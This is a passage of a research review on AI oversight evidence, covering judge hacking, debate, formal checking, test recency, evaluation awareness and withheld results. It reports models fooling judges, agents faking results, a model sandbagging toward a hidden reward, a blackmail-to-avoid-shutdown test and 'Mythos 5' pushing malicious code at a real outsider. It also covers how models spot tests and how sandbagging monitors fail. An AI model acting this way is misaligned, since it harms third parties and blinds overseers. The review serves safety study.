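The judge alone solved 66.7% of the problems. With that as the floor, as in the original definition, debate recovered 76% of the gap and training without debate recovered 56%. Either floor is valid, but the 45% isn't comparable with the 97% from the Qwen experiment because they use different floors. The 45% is also imprecise because its denominator is less than five percentage points. It would be 23% at the lower end of the 95% interval for debate's accuracy.

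The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when a model has passed its peak. To achieve it, the researchers limited the critic's comments to 150 words or fewer, because in early trials without a limit the critic won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with long comments. When the judge was not allowed to reason before answering, the model learned to fool it faster, but letting the proposer reply to the critic made up for much of the difference. Extra rounds may therefore help in training even though they did not improve the single judgements.

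### Formal checking

Another approach gives part of the judgement to a theorem prover, a program that applies logic without guessing. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks an instruction into small factual questions and answers them from the agent's record. The theorem prover then works out whether the answers satisfy the instruction. In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March, although the flight lands on 16 March. An AI judge might miss the mismatch, but the theorem prover will catch it if the dates it receives are right.

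One study tested AI judges, with and without formal checking, on agents that sometimes faked results instead of admitting failure. Both the agents and the judges were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Without formal checking, the judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents, but only 62% to 71% about the largest. With formal checking, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, even when the smallest model judged the largest.

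Formal checking did less well on two other tests, of unsafe actions and of broken constraints, where it was right 64% to 84% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. It still beat the ordinary judges, but they did not get steadily worse as the Qwen agents grew. A faked result may be unusually easy to reduce to simple facts, such as whether a file exists. Deciding whether an action was harmful depends more on the language model, which makes the same kinds of mistakes as before.

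### Is it the gap or the judge?

These studies don't show whether supervision fails because the model is too far ahead of the judge or because the judge is poor in absolute terms. If only the gap matters, developers have to improve the judge whenever they improve the model. If the judge's own ability matters, a judge that is good enough might remain useful for several generations of models.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied the two separately. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on school mathematics problems, with the approval of a judge as their reward. There were eight judges in all, giving twelve combinations. Wang measured how badly each judge was fooled by

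fooled fraction = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀)

where *F* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts late in training and *F*₀ is the share it accepted at the start. If a judge goes from accepting 27% of wrong answers to accepting 86%, the fooled fraction is 0.59/0.73, or 81%.

In one planned comparison, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a judge 6 times its size and the 1.5-billion-parameter model had one 5 times its size. If the size gap were decisive, the smaller model should have taken at least as long to fool its judge, but it did so 3.5 times sooner. Across all twelve combinations, the fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), but only −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). The intervals overlap substantially, and Wang accepts that twelve combinations are too few to settle which factor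 matters more.

Size was a poor predictor of a judge's quality. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different developers, ended with fooled fractions of 37%, 67% and 85%.

The main weakness of Wang's study is that almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the model it judged, so the study provides little evidence about supervisors that are less capable than the models they supervise. Wang's measure of judge quality also depends on the capability gap between judge and model. All four judges that Wang tested with both models were worse at telling the larger model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. One fell from 0.74 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale when they kept the judges fixed and made the deceptive agents more capable.

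The two explanations are therefore less opposed than they seem. The important factor is how well a judge can tell good work from bad in the output of the model it supervises. This depends on both the judge and the model, so a developer has to test the judge on the new model's own answers.

### People assisted by AI

Developers also rely on human supervisors, who can use AI to help them check AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer, and they knew that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% before they consulted the model to 71% afterwards. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its first answer.

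These people closed 80% of the gap between their own ability and the model's, as measured by the formula for performance gap recovered. But deferring to the model every time would have closed 100% of the gap without any supervision. Human studies therefore need to compare their results with plain deference and report separately on the cases in which the model is wrong. Showing people arguments for both answers helped in those cases but had no clear benefit overall.

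In a second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people assisted by AI had outperformed both people alone and AI alone. They concluded that part of this success probably came from facts the people knew and the model didn't. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

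### How close these tests came to the frontier

None of these experiments involved supervising a model that was at the frontier in December 2026. The table shows which models the researchers used and how they knew the right answers.

| Study | Supervisor | Supervised model | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion | Labels in existing datasets |
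| Jin and colleagues | Open models, 1.7 to 3.8 billion | Open models, 4 to 14 billion | Exam answers and checkable instructions |
| Elasky and colleagues | Up to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Program tests and puzzle solutions |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Mathematics answers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models and Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Majority vote of three AI models |
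| Wang | Open models, 0.6 to 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion | Mathematics answers |
| Recchia and colleagues | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Questions with known answers |

Elasky and colleagues came closest, but Claude Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model when their results appeared in May 2026. By late November, their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was 21 points below the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

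Researchers often use small open models for practical reasons. Wen and colleagues chose theirs partly because each training run took less than two hours. Measuring the strong ceiling also requires training the strong model on correct answers, which outsiders can't do with a closed model unless its developer offers such training. Figures for performance gap recovered at the frontier would therefore have to come mostly from developers. Outsiders could repeat tests of critique, debate and formal checking on each new public model, because these methods need no training when researchers use them only to judge answers.

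### The missing answer key

These studies can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers. Such answers are scarcest where models exceed their supervisors, because nobody can write an answer key for questions that only the model can solve. Kenton and colleagues point out that where correct answers exist, a developer would train on them and wouldn't need a weak judge. They give open-ended research and summarizing very long documents as examples of tasks that do need one.

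A developer with only the judge's verdicts and no answer key can mistake failure for success. In the worst case in Wang's experiments, the judge accepted 62% of a model's answers at the start of training and 100% at the end, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%.

An experiment can also rely on an answer key without anyone noticing. Jin and colleagues trained a strong model on the weak critic's comments, but kept only the comments that led to a correct revised answer, which required knowing the correct answers. Their science result also depends on when training stops. Average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the last round, and they would have needed an answer key to know which round to keep.

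Zhou and colleagues made their key by having GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 vote. This works only while the voters are more reliable than the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor gives yes-or-no verdicts with accuracy *a*, the key is right with probability *k*, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

*ak* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*)

If the supervisor is right 95% of the time and the answer key is right 90% of the time, the supervisor's measured accuracy is only 86%. A worse supervisor that made the same mistakes as the key would score 100%. Such a test would favour supervisors that make the same mistakes as the voters, which is a real danger when both are language models with similar training.

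Evaluators have some ways around the problem. They can use questions that experts can answer but the supervisor can't, though this stops working once models surpass the experts. Mathematics and programming provide hard problems with checkable answers, but a judge that does well on these may do badly on a research plan. Kenton's and Elasky's teams both leave that question open. Evaluators can also plant faults, as in the interpretability audits, and count how many the supervisor finds. They know the answers however capable the model is, but the test covers only the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

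## Whether to count results from older models

Much of the evidence on robustness, interpretability and oversight comes from models that are less capable than the newest ones. One response is a frontier-only rule, which counts a result only if the researchers tested one of the most capable models available at the time. This rule would leave evidence that is more relevant to current risks, but much less of it.

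### How far behind the frontier published tests are

Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large database of academic work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 18,574 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education, and could place 12,668 of them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each paper, they took the most capable model tested and compared its score with that of the best public model on the date of the test.

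The median paper used a model 10.45 points behind the frontier, and this gap grew by about 4 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models researchers used improved at only about two thirds of the frontier's pace. GPT-4o, from May 2024, was still the most common choice in papers from early 2026.

In 82% of the papers, the best model tested was behind the frontier, so a rule that accepted only the single best model would discard them. A rule with a margin of 5 points would still discard more than half.

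These figures depend on when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The table shows how much this assumption matters.

| Papers included | Assumed time from test to publication, if not stated | Median distance from the frontier |
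|---|---|---|
| All with a score | 0 days | 14.84 points |
| All with a score | 180 days | 10.45 points |
| All with a score | 365 days | 3.83 points |
| The 746 that state a test date | No assumption needed | 3.52 points |

One possible reason for the gap between 10.45 and 3.52 is that the assumed 180 days between testing and publication is too short. If researchers tested their models a year before publication, the comparison uses a frontier that is six months too recent, and the frontier rose by about 6 points in six months. Assuming a year instead gives a median close to the one for papers that state their dates.

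The other reason is that papers with dates differ from papers without them. In medicine, 28% of papers gave a date, compared with only 5% in programming. Researchers who record the date may also take more care to choose a current model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not separate these explanations, and they warn against attributing the differences between the rows to publication delay.

The share of papers that a frontier-only rule would exclude is therefore uncertain. A 5-point margin would keep more than half of the papers that state their dates. But readers see a paper after publication, when the frontier has moved again. The first row mostly uses publication dates, so it better reflects their situation, and there the typical paper's best model is almost 15 points behind the frontier.

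Medical research shows a similar trend in calendar time. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model named in each study and the study's publication. The mean rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the mean would have risen to almost 33 months. Switching to newer families prevented a little over half of that increase.

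*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examines 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. At the ECI's recent pace of 18 points a year, a model that led the index at its release would be about 14 points behind by then. In 35 of the studies, at least one model already had a successor from the same developer, but only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono picked the studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

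None of these counts covers safety research, and no one appears to have published one that does. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* comes closest, rating how much safety papers depended on capable models. The share that depended on frontier models was 6.5% in 2023 and 1.9% in 2025, though it was 7.3% among the most cited quarter of papers. These ratings measure how much a paper needed capable models, not how far behind the frontier its models were, since a paper can test the newest model without needing its abilities. They suggest that most safety researchers can work with weaker models and so have little reason to keep up with the frontier.

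### Why researchers test older models

Journal publication takes time. In Iacono's sample, the newest model in each paper had a median age of 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Even quick publication after acceptance may not help much. One article appeared three days after acceptance, and its newest model was already about 287 days old.

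Medical trials show how hard it is to tell whether a study's model is old because the research took a long time or because the researchers chose an old model. The median randomised trial in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data tested a model 21 months old, compared with 3 months for preprints. Trials may take longer, but they also more often tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating (62% of trials, against 16% of preprints). Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model causes the lag, rather than the length of the research.

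The data don't fully support that conclusion. Only 22 trials named a family still under development. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 may have used a current model, and may be in the "discontinued" group because that model was obsolete by the time the results came out. The study also appears to date a family by its latest release, so a trial that used an early version of GPT-4 would look more current than it was. Publication delay and the choice of older models probably both matter.

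Cost is another likely cause. In about a third of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score, researchers tested a model even though a more capable one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available on the estimated test date. If those dates are right, publication delay can't explain the choice, but a lower price could. Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure researchers' reasons.

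Better models also require harder tests, which cost more to build. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) gives the example of EquiStamp, a company asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the rival bidders.

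The main obstacle to studying what happens inside frontier models is that most have closed weights. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models, extracted with the help of a language model from papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the findings that came from changing something inside a model concerned open models. With closed models such as GPT, researchers were mostly limited to measuring and comparing behaviour. The catalogue covers AI research in general, so the pattern may be stronger or weaker in safety work.

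If the best open-weight models are still four to eight months behind the best closed ones, as UK AISI reported in 2025, this obstacle alone puts outsiders roughly 6 to 12 ECI points behind the frontier at the recent pace of progress. A rule that counted only results from models within 5 points of the frontier would then exclude any outsider's study of a model's internals from the start.

Outsiders cannot test internal models. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called it a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks but had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it trains many such exploratory versions.

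The distance may have grown since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of those debates are about whether to keep frontier models for internal use only, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If the companies stopped releasing frontier models, outside researchers could test only models that were already well behind the frontier.

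### Access and better reporting

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that research funders pay for access to frontier models. They worry that otherwise only a few rich laboratories with close ties to industry will be able to test these models properly. Funding would help researchers who now choose a cheap model, but it wouldn't give them the weights of closed models or access to internal ones.

Only developers can provide those. Some evaluators told Axios that outside testing should happen while a model is still in training. Such tests could also cover models that a developer never releases, which would make them more useful than earlier access to models about to be released. But the developer would have to agree to the tests, or a government would have to require them.

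Researchers who need weights can at least study open models more systematically. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses how to test whether a finding about one model holds for others. The models that companies release are a poor sample for this because commercial interests determine which ones exist. The paper recommends collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and calls for more open models trained under controlled conditions. Researchers could use these collections to see how changing one feature of a model affects a method's results, although the models are far from the frontier.

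Reporting checklists take less effort. Gringras and Salahshoor's checklist has 13 items, three of which they consider essential: the exact version of the model, the kind of model the conclusions are about, and whether its reasoning mode was on. Stating these three would take about two sentences. Only 21% of papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on, even in the full text.

The test date is on the checklist but isn't one of its three essential items, although a separate specification for the same checklist treats it as essential. The specification is right, because a reader who doesn't know the date can't tell how current a test was. The median distance from the frontier ranged from about 4 to 15 points depending on the assumed date.

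Iacono adds that authors should word their findings as dated observations. The 2024 finding "GPT-4o got 68% of questions right in September 2024" will stay true, but the next release may make "language models get 68% of questions right" false. When a journal accepts their paper, authors could also add a note on which newer models have come out since the tests. Both steps would make it harder to mistake old results for current ones.

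### The argument for discarding older results

A safety method that works on one model may fail on a stronger one, and nobody can tell from the older model alone which methods will fail. UK AISI found an example when it tested ways of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that hid dangerous abilities this way might be released without the safeguards it needed.

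The institute tested two kinds of detector on models it had told to underperform. One was a monitor that read the model's answers and written reasoning. The other was a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitors got worse as tasks became harder. Both detectors lost accuracy when the institute then tried them on a larger model with a more complex task that involved using external tools.

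An assessor who had seen only the first results might have recommended the probes for any model and any task. But the second test changed both the model and the task, so it doesn't show that the model's size caused the drop in accuracy. The institute's own explanation is that models make more honest mistakes on difficult tasks, and a detector can confuse these with deliberate ones. That explanation fits the monitors better than the probes, since difficulty had not reduced the probes' accuracy on small models. The institute gives no figures for the drop, so it isn't clear whether the detectors became useless or only somewhat worse.

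One of the weak-to-strong methods that Wen and colleagues tested more clearly failed to carry over. It worked well on small models but produced no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

A related problem in interpretability is that most findings come from a narrow range of models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says the vast majority of the work has studied just three families, one kind of image model and two kinds of text model. It describes the question of whether the findings apply to other models as somewhat open. Future frontier models may also have different designs, so even a finding that holds for every current model might not apply to them.

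Supporters of a strict rule can also point to how people use old results. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the papers they studied draw conclusions in their abstracts about AI in general, rather than about the models tested. A doctor or an official who reads only the abstract won't know that the model was out of date. Safety papers may have the same fault. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* supports research on small models but criticizes papers that present results from models over a year old as current. This criticism reflects one reader's impression rather than a count of such papers.

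### The argument for keeping them

Researchers develop most methods on small models first, where experiments take little enough compute to repeat many times. They developed sparse autoencoders this way before applying them to GPT-4 or Claude. If they had disregarded the early results, they would have had little basis for choosing which methods to try on larger models.

Older models are also necessary for measuring a trend. To find out whether a detector gets worse as models improve, researchers need models that differ widely in capability. When they fit a straight line to the results, the uncertainty in its slope is roughly

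uncertainty in slope ≈ *σ* / (*s* × √*n*)

where *σ* is the scatter of the scores around the line, *s* is the spread of the models' capability and *n* is the number of models. Suppose that the scores scatter by 4 percentage points. With 20 models and a spread of 10 ECI points, the uncertainty is about 0.09 percentage points per ECI point. With five frontier models and a spread of 2 points, it is about 0.9, ten times as large. If the detector really loses half a percentage point of accuracy for each ECI point, the first study would detect the decline easily, but the second could not distinguish it from no decline at all. A frontier-only rule would therefore hide the kind of deterioration that its supporters fear.

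The rule would also soon exclude most results, because a model that leads the ECI falls 5 points behind in about 100 days. If readers applied the 5-point margin on the day of publication, the typical preprint in Iacono's sample could still qualify, but the typical journal article could not. The evidence would then include almost no peer-reviewed work, and much of it would come from people who can publish within weeks.

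The people with access to the most capable models are disproportionately the developers' own staff. If the rule included internal models, almost nobody else could produce a result that counted, and companies would be the only judges of their own products. A rule limited to public models is fairer to outsiders, but it still excludes anyone whose research requires access to model weights.

Finally, a result from an older model remains true of that model. Iacono argues that the range of conclusions it can support narrows over time, faster for some claims than for others. A ranking of models or a statement that AI can't do a certain task may be wrong after one release, while a finding about how far people trust a chatbot's advice may last for years. Old results also matter where the old model is still in use. People can run a downloaded open-weight model for as long as they like, so evidence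 that its safeguards fail remains important after a better model appears.

### Counting a trend and retesting on the newest model

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Researchers have to test a safeguard on today's best model to learn whether it works there, but they also need results from older models to learn how the safeguard's performance changes with capability. The sensible middle course is to use the older results to predict how the safeguard will perform on the newest model, and then test the prediction.

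Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sandbagging detector is right 90% of the time on a model with an ECI of 130, 88% at 140 and 86% at 150. Its accuracy falls 0.2 percentage points per ECI point, so if that trend continues, it should be right 81.4% of the time at 173. Researchers test it on 400 cases with a model at 173, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the detector is right 80% of the time, the trend has held, and the older results were a good guide. If it is right only 60% of the time, something changed between 150 and 173. The older results would still help to locate where the detector began to fail, but they wouldn't be evidence that it works now.

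The older results and the retest are much more useful together. On its own, the 80% could be part of a slow decline or the start of a collapse, and without the retest, the 81.4% would be an extrapolation well beyond the tested range.

A retest should include the old task as well as any new one. If UK AISI had also run the larger model on the earlier tasks, it could have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from the change of model. Running the small models on the new task would have been informative too, but may not have been possible. If a small model can't use the tools, it will fail every time, and a detector will have no successful runs to compare with the deliberate failures.

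*Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* proposes making such retests routine. Developers already run some safety tests on each new model and publish the results in system cards, but according to the paper, the cards from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI can be very limited. System cards are also less likely to include research that doesn't resemble a standard evaluation. Researchers rarely run the missing tests because repeating an old experiment seldom leads to a full publication. The paper suggests giving the work to newcomers to the field, and says one trusted undergraduate would be enough to analyse the results.

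That may be too optimistic about the work involved. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* acknowledges that old code can be hard to run on new models, and its organisers plan to start mainly with papers they have already replicated. This is practical, but which results stay current will then depend partly on how easy they are to rerun. A safeguard that a company relies on for its newest model should have priority even if its code is hard to run.

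Not every result needs a full retest. Iacono recommends deciding how thoroughly to retest a claim by how sensitive it is to a new model release and how much depends on the claim. The table applies this idea to safety research.

| Claim | What results from older models can support | What to test on the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard protects today's best model | A prediction | The safeguard itself, with current attacks |
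| A method weakens as models improve | Most of the trend | One more point, to see whether the trend holds |
| Models make a certain kind of error | A list of cases to check | A sample of earlier failures |
| People trust an AI adviser too much | Much of the claim | Little, unless the new model behaves very differently |

The middle course still requires access to frontier models. Anyone who can pay for a public model can repeat a question-and-answer test on it. But using a probe requires access to the model's activations, and testing a training method requires the ability to train the model, so for closed models the developer would have to run the outsiders' code and report the results. If the developer refuses, readers should treat the method as untested at the frontier, however well it did on open models.

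The same applies when a company's staff already use an internal model much stronger than any public one. A retest on the best public model is current for the public, but for the company it is a result from an older model. The company needs to repeat the test on the model its staff are using before it relies on the safeguard internally.

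## Models that recognise tests and developers that withhold results

Researchers who test the newest model can still get a misleading score. The model may behave better than usual because it recognises the test, or its developer may publish only some of the results. If either problem grows from one generation of models to the next, it also distorts the trend.

### How well models recognise tests

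A model with evaluation awareness recognises that someone is testing it, whether or not it says so. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can recognise tests when asked directly. They gathered 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models then answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally.

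The researchers scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. The scores of OpenAI's models, for instance, rose from 0.78 to 0.83 over three releases.

A change of that size could also come from the measurement. Different questions bring out awareness in different models, and using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The source of the real conversations also affected the measurement, because the models rated those written by Claude as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini. Li and colleagues therefore chose questions separately for each model and adjusted for the source.

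Recognising a test when asked is different from considering during a task whether it is a test. UK AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 through simulated hacking exercises that were really tests of its conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model raised the possibility of such a test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but correctly identified the exercise's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

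### Awareness that a model does not put into words

A model may also recognise a test during a task without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into sentences. It found signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test. In conversations with real users who had let Anthropic train on their data, it was under 1%.

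Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random points in each answer and counted the answer if even one translation showed awareness of being tested. The 26% therefore doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test on 26% of the problems. If the points were independent, signs of awareness at only 0.6% of them would produce that result. Checking 10 points per answer would then have given 6%, and checking 100 would have given 45%. The researchers used the same procedure on tests and real conversations, so the difference between 26% on tests and under 1% in real conversations is more informative than either figure alone.

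We can't check these figures directly, because we can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether their measure changed as expected. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they added a pattern associated with testing to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting the test questions to look more realistic tended to lower it. The measure is therefore useful for comparing two tests, but it can't establish how often the model is aware of being tested.

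The method also produces false positives and false negatives. It counted two of 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic as showing awareness of being tested, but both were conversations about designing tests. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the method detected less awareness than the model expressed in its written reasoning. The model's remarks about testing took up a small part of a long answer, so the 50 random points often missed them.

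### How rising awareness distorts a trend

Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, *u* its rate of misconduct when it doesn't, and *v* its rate when it does. The test then measures

measured misconduct = (1 − *a*) × *u* + *a* × *v*

If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its misconduct rate there is close to *u*. The table shows the effect of awareness rising from 20% to 80% if the model never misbehaves when it is aware (*v* = 0).

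| Invented case | Runs in which the model is aware | Misconduct when unaware | Measured misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Year 2, conduct unchanged | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Year 2, conduct twice as bad | 80% | 20% | 4% |

In the last row, measured misconduct halves even though actual misconduct doubles. An evaluator who knew *a* could correct for this by dividing the measured rate by 1 − *a*, since 4% / 0.2 gives the actual rate of 20%. But an awareness estimate of 70% would give 13%, and an estimate of 90% would give 40%. The correction needs an accurate absolute figure for awareness, which no current method provides.

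UK AISI ran into this problem after a real incident. During one of its hacking exercises in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

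That looks like very fast progress, but the newer models also far more often suspected that they were in an alignment test. UK AISI says it can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied the same incident and suggested that better training may have contributed.

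According to the formula, if Mythos 5.1 were as dangerous as Mythos 5 when unaware of the test and harmless when aware, it would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to score 0.3%. The newer models' reasoning also fits Anthropic's account, because they mostly held back on the grounds that an attack was harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles. This evidence is weak, since a model that recognised the test might write the same reasons. Still, awareness would have to be almost universal to explain the whole drop, and a mixture of the two causes seems more likely.

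Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these exercises, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. But Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. A model that recognises a simulation has less reason to be careful, so part of the rise in attempts may come from better detection of simulations.

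Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take such misconduct seriously, because a model can be wrong about what is simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described its real target as a simulated character. When the researchers recreated the situation and added evidence that the person was real, the model increasingly agreed, if asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it kept attacking. Mythos 5 would have scored much better on a test made up only of questions than on a test of its behaviour.

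### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the most worrying way a model could use evaluation awareness. It would hide dangerous abilities and undermine comparisons between models of similar capability, because the sandbagging model would be matched with weaker ones.

UK AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and found no case of a model doing this spontaneously. If the search could catch every case, the true rate was probably below about 0.11%, or one transcript in 900. If it could catch only half, that limit doubles. The second assumption may be closer to the truth, since UK AISI's own detectors became less accurate on a larger model with a harder task. The search also did not cover models released since.

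Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The limitations it lists for this argument include the possibilities that hidden capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a related behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it instructions that included a formula rewarding even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The translated activations indicated that the model had identified which answers earned the reward and had represented the prompt as a possible alignment test. The setting was artificial, and small changes to the prompt altered the result, but the experiment shows that a model can give a worse answer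 because of how it expects to be graded, without any sign of this in its written output.

### Results that developers withhold

Selective publication can distort a trend in the same way as test awareness. Suppose a developer runs five tests, finds misconduct in 2%, 3%, 5%, 12% and 28% of runs, and publishes all five results, which average 10%. A year later it gets the same results but publishes only the lowest three, which average 3.3%. Misconduct appears to have fallen by two thirds, although every published number is correct.

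Companies have become less open overall. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score how much AI companies disclose about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Not all of the fall comes from companies disclosing less, because the 2025 edition used some new criteria and included several companies for the first time. The index measures disclosure in general, so a low score is not evidence that a company is hiding bad safety results.

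METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic gives more direct evidence that withheld material can matter. Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the company's report, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still accepted the company's low estimate of risk, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion about current risk but placed too much trust in the monitoring, which may be needed to keep later models safe.

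More was missing from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the following month. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did so because this information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly. METR adds that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

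Developers have other good reasons to withhold information. A detailed account of how a safeguard failed could help attackers break it again, and records of an incident may identify the people affected. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because models may learn to recognise it. When Anthropic translated Opus 4.6's activations on SWE-bench problems into text, the benchmark's name sometimes appeared in the descriptions. Readers cannot tell from an omission alone whether it protects the public or the company.

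Companies sometimes publish results that reflect badly on them. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological risks.

### Partial remedies

More realistic tests should be harder to recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the questions in eleven tests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Evaluators could also use Li and colleagues' method to find which tests models recognise most easily, and replace those first.

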